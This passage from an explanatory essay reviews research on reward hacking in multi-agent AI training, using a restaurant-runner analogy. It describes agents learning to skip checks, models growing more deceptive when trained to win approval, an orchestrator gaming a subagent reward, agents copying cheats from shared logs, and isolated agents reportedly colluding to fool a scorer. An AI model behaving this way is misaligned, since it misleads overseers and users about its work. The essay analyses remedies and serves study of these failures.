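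Luo and colleagues instead rewarded the evidence behind a verdict. With the full log, a correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one -1. Without it, rejecting earned 0 and accepting earned -1, even if the work was fine. They also gave each message and note credit for the verdicts it affected. After training, the rate of joint unchecked approval fell from 65 to 1 percent, with no detectable loss in the agents' performance on their own tasks. When the game allowed agents to send whole logs, the share of verdicts that were acceptances backed by a log rose from 40.5 to 50.5 percent, so the agents had not learned to reject everything.

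The study is good evidence that accurate feedback on results can teach agents to skip a check, and that a different reward can reverse this. But in the study, software could verify exactly whether a log had arrived. A supervisor in the kitchen would need something similar, such as a camera that records whether the runner lifted the lid. Both agents also shared one policy, so the study doesn't show what happens when two separate learners adapt to each other.

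### Outdoing a rival

Now suppose the supervisor compares two runners after each trip. The runner that looks better gets +1 and the other gets -1. If they look the same, both get 0. As before, an empty dish looks better.

| First runner | Second runner | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full dish | Full dish | 0, 0 |
| Empty dish | Full dish | +1, -1 |
| Full dish | Empty dish | -1, +1 |
| Empty dish | Empty dish | 0, 0 |

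Each runner gains 1 by switching to an empty dish, whatever the other does. When both switch, they are back to 0 and the diners have nothing to eat. The gain from switching is also five times the 0.2 that a runner gained under separate ratings. Under the COACH rule with the same settings, half of a runner's dishes would be empty after about 190 trips instead of 950.

The nearest experiment supports only part of this argument about incentives. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people, all simulated by another language model, chose between them. The researchers then trained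 the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The table shows the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means that the trained model won 55 percent of its contests against the original. Another language model checked for misleading claims in the sales task and for figures that did not appear in the source in the other two tasks.

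| Task | Model | Gain in approval (points) | Misleading or invented claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but most of the increases were small. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, represents a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. In sales, the increase for Llama was smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the original model. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs a gain in approval from one training run with a rise in deception from another, which makes the trade-off look clearer than it was.

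A test with real people confirmed part of the result. In 925 choices between product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2 percent of the time, close to the simulated audience's 55.9 percent. The test covered only sales and did not measure whether the descriptions misled people.

The simulated raters have other limits. Some of the personas were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, education and income, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased on average, but election disinformation did not. Real customers can also return a product that doesn't match its description, which El and Zou acknowledge might reduce the deception.

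The two versions in each training contest came from the same model, although the paper describes competition between agents. The experiment shows what can happen when training keeps whatever wins approval, much like the single-agent cases of pleasing a rater, but it does not show two learners responding to each other's tricks.

### Language-model teams that game their rewards

A language model trained to run a team of subagents can game its reward. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main agent that splits a task into parts and sends them to subagents working in parallel. At first, such an agent tends to do everything itself, so the developers added a reward for creating subagents. The main agent can collect this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, a failure the report calls spurious parallelism.

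Moonshot added a bonus for subtasks that subagents finish, and reduced both this bonus and the existing one to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the result. The reduction probably matters more than the added bonus, because a main agent could also earn that bonus by handing out trivial subtasks. Moonshot also limited the length of the longest chain of work instead of the total number of steps. If three subagents split a 12-step task evenly and work in parallel, the longest chain is four steps. If there are 12 subagents but one does all the work, the longest chain is 12 steps, so the other 11 don't shorten it.

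The report doesn't give the frequency of spurious parallelism or test each remedy separately. In an outside comparison, *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once of the models tested. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5's heavy use of subagents could be an effect of the early bonus, but the comparison doesn't prove this, since the model may just be poor at dividing work.

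Kimi's developers trained only the main agent and kept its subagents fixed, because they couldn't tell from a wrong final answer which agent had made the mistake. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a system that trains both roles together. It divides credit for the team's result according to what each subagent's report contributed, and it measures parallel work without rewarding it. This removes the bonus that Kimi's main agent could exploit, but subagents might still learn to write reports that look more useful than they are.

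The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several recurring failures, including spurious parallelism and free-riding. Another can occur when the language model that checks a team's work comes from the same family as the agents being trained. The checker and the agents can drift together until the checker's approval no longer carries any information.

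### Weighing the remedies

Keeping separate records would stop the new runner from reading about the first one's empty dishes, but either runner could still discover the trick alone, and useful lessons and warnings would be hidden too. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single message from an honest teammate cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Separation can also fail. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had worked together to fool the scorer.

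It would be better for the kitchen to share only deliveries that someone has checked. Vaid similarly recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The designer should check a delivery before its rating enters the log, because after a warning, 82 percent of agents copied a cheat that the record had already marked as accepted, compared with 20 percent for an unlabelled cheat.

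It is hard to reward robots for reporting faults without also rewarding them for the faults themselves. In the example of the missing fish, reporting lowers the runner's rating from +0.7 to -0.6, so a bonus has to exceed 1.3 points to make reporting worthwhile. But with a bonus that large, the runner earns more by reporting the cook's mistake than by delivering a perfect dish.

Keeping the cook's mistakes out of the runner's rating is safer. The runner could earn +0.7 for either delivering a good dish or correctly reporting a bad one, with a penalty for false reports. Luo and colleagues' reward works similarly, giving +1 for a correct verdict backed by the log, whether it is an acceptance or a rejection. Someone still has to check the dish to find out whether the report is true.

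Another agent could do some of that checking. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, separate checkers blocked most of the cheats, but the strictest checkers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most checkers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the automated test. A robot that inspects dishes should therefore not see the supervisor's ratings.

Measuring each agent's outcomes seems the most useful of these remedies, because it doesn't depend on how the trick spread. Suppose a restaurant has eight runners, someone checks 50 random dishes from each every week, and 80 percent normally arrive full and at the right table. If one runner's share falls to 40 percent, the team's share falls only to 75 percent. A rule that stops training when the team's share drops below 74 percent would miss the problem in about seven weeks out of ten. A rule that stops training when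 any runner gets fewer than 30 of its 50 dishes right would catch it in the first week more than 99 percent of the time, with about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over 20 weeks.

Counting at the tables isn't enough to identify who was at fault. If the cook leaves the fish out of a bowl, the mistake counts against the runner, so somebody also has to check dishes at the counter. The counts should stay out of the training reward, as with a single robot. With several robots, rewarding runners for their own counts would also let one do better by taking the easy tables and leaving the far ones to the others.
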